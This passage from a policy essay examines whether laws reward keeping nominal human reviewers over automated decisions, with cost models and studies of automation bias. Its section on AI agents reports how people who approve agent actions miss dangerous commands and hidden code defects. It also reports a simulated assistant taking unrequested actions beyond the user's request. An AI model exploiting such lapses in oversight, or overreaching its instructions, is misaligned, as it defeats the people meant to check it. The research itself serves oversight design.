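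The developer's position is weaker if the screen read "no known allergies" when the software had no allergy data. The doctor then had a false reason to trust the recommendation and no notice of the missing data, which the FDA wants developers to disclose. The agency could decide that the product never met the fourth criterion and was an unauthorised device. That decision might support the patient's argument that the design was defective, but it would not by itself entitle the patient to compensation, because patients cannot sue to enforce the federal device rules.

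A program designed to choose antibiotics for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, would be a medical device. Its developer would have to meet the FDA's requirements, including any required review, before selling it. The doctor might still accept the recommendation within seconds, but the law would not assume that the doctor had time to check it.

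## Do these definitions reward keeping a nominal human?

Several rules, including the FDA's exemption for advice that a doctor can check, place fewer requirements on a company when a person takes part in a decision. The table compares them with rules that make no allowance for human involvement.

| Case | Deciding words | Who classifies the system first | Who answers if a person decides or supervises | Who answers if nobody does | Who checks that the person matters |
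|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon weapons | "select and engage" | The service developing the weapon | Operators, commanders, the state | Commanders, the state | Officials, before fielding |
| Targeting software | "weapon system" | The armed forces | The approving officer, commanders, the state | Commanders, the state | Investigators, after a strike |
| American driver assistance | "Level 2" | The manufacturer | Mainly the driver | The car's maker or operator | Investigators and juries, after a crash |
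| British self-driving cars (not yet in force) | "with a view to immediate intervention" | The secretary of state | The driver | The insurer pays; the authorised company must keep the car safe | Officials check that the car needs nobody watching |
| German cars | "automated", "autonomous" | The manufacturer, subject to approval | The holder, and the driver if at fault | The holder, and the technical supervisor if negligent | Courts, after an accident |
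| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" | The organisation using the data | That organisation, under general data rules | That organisation, under stricter rules | Regulators and courts, usually after a complaint |
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Intended purpose | The provider | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Regulators |
| New York hiring tools | "substantially assist or replace" | The employer | The employer, perhaps with no audit | The employer, with an audit | A city agency, mostly after complaints |
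| Health insurance in California | "medical necessity" | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, for breaking the law | State regulators |
| American medical software | "independently review" | The developer | Mainly the doctor and hospital | The developer, as a device maker | Nobody routinely |

In nine of the ten rows, the body that builds or uses the system classifies it first. Most checks on the human happen only after someone has complained or been hurt.

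Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Green warns that this wording may encourage agencies to add a human who approves whatever the software produces. By analogy with greenwashing, Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for vague claims about a human in the loop that make a system look better than it is.

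Applied to all these laws, the charge runs as follows:

1. A company's duties fall when a person takes part in the decision.
2. A nominal human costs less than a meaningful one.
3. Outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.
4. Companies will therefore choose the nominal human.

### Where a human reduces the duties

Human involvement can put a decision outside the GDPR's Article 22 and California's privacy rules, and a supervising driver kept Tesla outside California's permit system. But human involvement doesn't affect whether a hiring tool is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, or whether Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI applies. In New York, whether a hiring tool needs an audit depends more on how much weight its score carries than on whether a recruiter is involved, so an employer could avoid an audit by adding a writing test instead of a person.

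A company that avoids a special rule by keeping a nominal human may still be liable for the harm. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence, so a bank gains little in a negligence case by blaming its own clerk. It may even be worse off, because it is then liable for the clerk's mistakes as well as the software's.

But this reply holds only when the company employs the supervisor. Tesla's drivers are its customers, and the doctor who accepts a program's advice usually works for a hospital, not the developer. These companies pay the supervisor no wages and can still blame the supervisor's lapse in court.

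Product liability also limits the advantage, because a design can be defective whatever its maker calls it. This helps a victim less if the law reduces the manufacturer's payment when a user also made a mistake. Florida law allows that reduction, but the EU's new directive does not.

### The price of ten seconds

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and pays its reviewers €30 an hour. The law exempts decisions with meaningful human involvement. It also lets the lender automate openly if it informs applicants, explains its decisions and reviews refusals on request. Meeting these three conditions would cost €300,000 a year.

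| Arrangement | Reviewers' time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sham review, ten seconds per decision | 278 hours | about €8,300 |
| Open automation with safeguards | Only on request | €300,000 |
| Careful review, ten minutes per decision | 16,667 hours | €500,000 |

The sham review saves about €291,700 compared with open automation. If the fine is €5 million, the sham stops paying off once the yearly chance of being fined passes about 6 percent (291,700 divided by 5,000,000). If the fine is €500,000, close to the most an employer in New York could owe for a year of violations, the sham pays off until that chance reaches 58 percent.

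Deterrence depends on the chance that a regulator both inspects the lender and proves its case. If the regulator inspects one lender in ten each year and proves its case half the time, that chance is 5 percent a year, which is too low to deter this lender.

If the chance rises to 8 percent, the sham costs €408,300 a year on average, including the expected fine. The lender therefore switches to open automation, which costs €300,000, rather than careful review, which still costs €500,000. Enforcement has removed the nominal human but has not led the lender to add meaningful human review. Applicants still gain, because they learn that software made the decision and can ask for a person to review it.

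The result is different if the law forbids open automation, as California's does for refusals of medical care. The lender can then choose only between the sham and careful review, and the sham is more profitable until the chance of a fine reaches almost 10 percent. Above that point, the lender switches to careful review. Between 6 and 10 percent, the lender uses the sham but would have automated openly if the law had allowed it.

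Careful review can also pay for itself. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong and careful reviewers catch half of those errors. If each correction is worth more than €200 to the lender, careful review becomes cheaper than open automation. A lender might earn that much from a good customer whom the software would have turned away. An insurer usually saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so it has less reason to look for such mistakes.

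Careful human review can take far more time than nominal review. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in all on the claims they denied over two months. At ten minutes per claim, those denials would have occupied about 150 doctors full time for the same period.

### What companies have done

Cigna's review times and the Amsterdam judgment against Uber are the best evidence that large companies use nominal reviewers. Neither shows why they do, since a company may start with a real review and let it become cursory as the workload grows.

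German banking provides a counterexample. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied consumer lending through a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19, about half of them employed by lenders. They write that Article 22 has led companies to include people for form's sake, but their interviewees described more varied practices. The banks' software marks an application green for approval, red for refusal or yellow if the result is unclear. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

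Staff could also bypass the software when a case did not fit its categories. One banker said an employee had processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Another described a man who had taken severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the software counted him as having no income.

These accounts come from people in and around the industry, many of whom have reason to value their own judgement, and the study did not measure how often staff changed a result. They still show that some lenders give reviewers real authority. Lenders have a commercial reason to do so in unclear cases, where a mistake in either direction costs them money.

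Companies may also keep people in supervisory roles for safety or to win customers' trust. Safety is a stronger reason than trust to want a competent supervisor, because customers reassured by a human reviewer seldom know what the reviewer does, and a nominal one may reassure them just as well.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even if a lender pays for ten minutes of human review per decision, the review may be poor. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict strangers' results in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the two kinds of advice almost identical.

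According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, students chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept its advice unchanged. Allowing them to adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors, where review matters most, than small ones. A trained loan officer might do better than students with no experience of the task, but the result suggests that a human can make software more acceptable without making it more accurate.

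Experienced staff had different weaknesses in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of loan or job applicants and chose one from each pair, either alone or with software that graded the applicants. One version ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on this second version could lead them to discriminate.

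The professionals followed the discriminatory software as readily as the fair software. Those working alone tended to favour women, but those using the discriminatory software favoured men. They still rejected the software's preferred applicant so often that they earned no more with its help than without it, although most would have earned more by following it every time. A reviewer can therefore often reject a machine's recommendations and still pass on its bias.

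Green describes both kinds of failure in public services. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London trusted their facial-recognition software too much, judging its matches correct at three times the true rate. Green also cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

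Expertise does not remove automation bias either. In a trial Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and the bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Relative skill seemed to matter, since the combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained accuracy when it was not. A pair can beat the person and still fall short of the AI, so the finding does not mean that AI made people worse at their jobs. But as software improves, it makes a general requirement for human review hard to defend on accuracy alone.

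### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or arranging a trip. Many ask the user to approve each action, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring this approval by default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and small-team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of them. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

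Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because none of their own code was at risk. However, the company's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. People appear to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Lay people did better in a shorter experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. Some of those they allowed were arguably helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, so an approval was not always a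 mistake.

More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were bad, compared with one command in a whole session in Anthropic's. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may well stop looking for problems they rarely find. If so, reviewers become less reliable as the software improves.

Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. They mostly told the assistant to ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

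Reviewers' confidence was just as misleading in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study in which Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with some programming knowledge complete a series of tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

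A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one.

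These results complicate the charge that companies knowingly keep nominal human reviewers. Reviewers who miss most errors may believe they are doing well, and their employer may believe them, so a company can end up with an ineffective reviewer in good faith.

There is still little evidence on how well human oversight works in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the other work is theoretical. Those experiments are a poor guide to how often a loan officer with ten years' experience catches a mistake.

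### Testing oversight by its results

A regulator could judge human review by what it achieves. Green proposes requiring a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency would publish the justification and could use the algorithm only after the justification passed public review. Adding a person would not make the algorithm acceptable without good evidence that the oversight works.

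One way to get such evidence is to insert known errors, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests and as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. The test should also compare the error rate of the reviewed decisions with that of the software alone. If the rates are the same, the reviewer has not improved accuracy but may still serve another purpose, such as explaining the decision to the person affected.

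Testing a reviewer requires known correct answers, which many decisions lack. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Inserted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and staff who know about the test may be more careful while it lasts. Even without these problems, a test with 50 errors is imprecise. A reviewer who catches 40 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

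If reviewers do badly, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training them to recognise fatigue, rotating them, and building pauses into the software at important points. Sending them fewer requests for approval might also help. A system like the German banks' yellow light lets reviewers concentrate on unclear cases, but it never sends them the cases that the software gets wrong with high confidence.

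### Logging time and disagreement

Checking logs takes less work than running tests and can expose an extreme case such as Cigna's. A long review is much weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer who must spend at least ten minutes on a file can leave it open without reading it.

In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference may be the time it took to repair the defect. Typing speed did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. An employer that monitored its reviewers more closely might therefore learn little about the quality of their work.

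Override rates are also easy to misread. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Frequent overrides don't guarantee a good review either, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

A quota for overrides would make matters worse. Suppose the lender's software is wrong in 2 percent of its 100,000 decisions and the regulator expects reviewers to change 5 percent. The reviewers must change 5,000 decisions, but only 2,000 are wrong, so they will overturn at least 3,000 correct ones. They could also meet the quota by picking files at random.

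### Making the operator prove it

The law could treat a decision as automated unless the company, which holds the evidence, proves that a person made a real difference to it. This would discourage sham reviews without more inspections. If the regulator still inspects one lender in ten but now wins nine out of ten cases over sham reviews, instead of half, the chance of a fine rises from 5 to 9 percent, and sham reviews are no longer profitable.

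Companies would respond by keeping better paperwork, so a reversed burden works best if they have to produce test results as well as policies and training records. It could be harsh on a small firm that reviews cases properly but keeps few records. It should not extend to criminal trials of individuals, where it would force an officer who approved a strike to prove their innocence.

### Duties and liability that ignore the human

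Legislators can remove the reward by imposing the same duties with or without a human. The EU's AI Act largely does this for its listed high-risk uses. But a careful company then gains nothing from its care. If the lender must spend €300,000 on safeguards either way, careful review costs another €500,000, and the lender will drop it unless the law also requires oversight or the review pays for itself. Companies may also start arguing over another boundary, such as whether a tool only performs a "preparatory" task. These duties also cover more systems, which gives opponents more reason to fight them, as they did in Colorado.

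Making whoever profits from the system liable gives companies a reason to care about results. Suppose the lender must compensate every applicant it wrongly refuses. If careful reviewers prevent 1,000 wrong refusals a year, saving €200 in compensation on each would cover the extra cost of careful review over open automation. But many victims never complain. If only one in five seeks compensation, roughly the share of Cigna's Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, the payment has to be €1,000 for the same effect.

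Such liability lets the lender choose between better software and better reviewers, which is an advantage if the reviewers catch few errors. But it can also lead a company to abandon a useful product or refuse borderline customers in ways that are hard to challenge. Several companies may profit from the same decision, as SCHUFA and the lender did, so the law must still specify which of them pays. People harmed will also go uncompensated if the company responsible lacks the money or insurance to pay.

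Bauer examines a voluntary version, in which a provider promises to pay its clients if the human behind its AI fails. When failure is hard to prove, the promised payment has to be larger than the loss. A client who would lose €10,000 and could prove the failure half the time needs a promise of €20,000 to break even on average. Some courts will not enforce a payment so far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as a reason to enforce one. Even if enforced, the promise would protect only the business that bought the service, not the applicant that business turned down.

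These forms of liability would have little effect on weapons in the United States, where courts have rejected combat-related claims against both the government and manufacturers. Tests before deployment and records of each attack are more realistic there, but the armed forces run the tests and keep the records.
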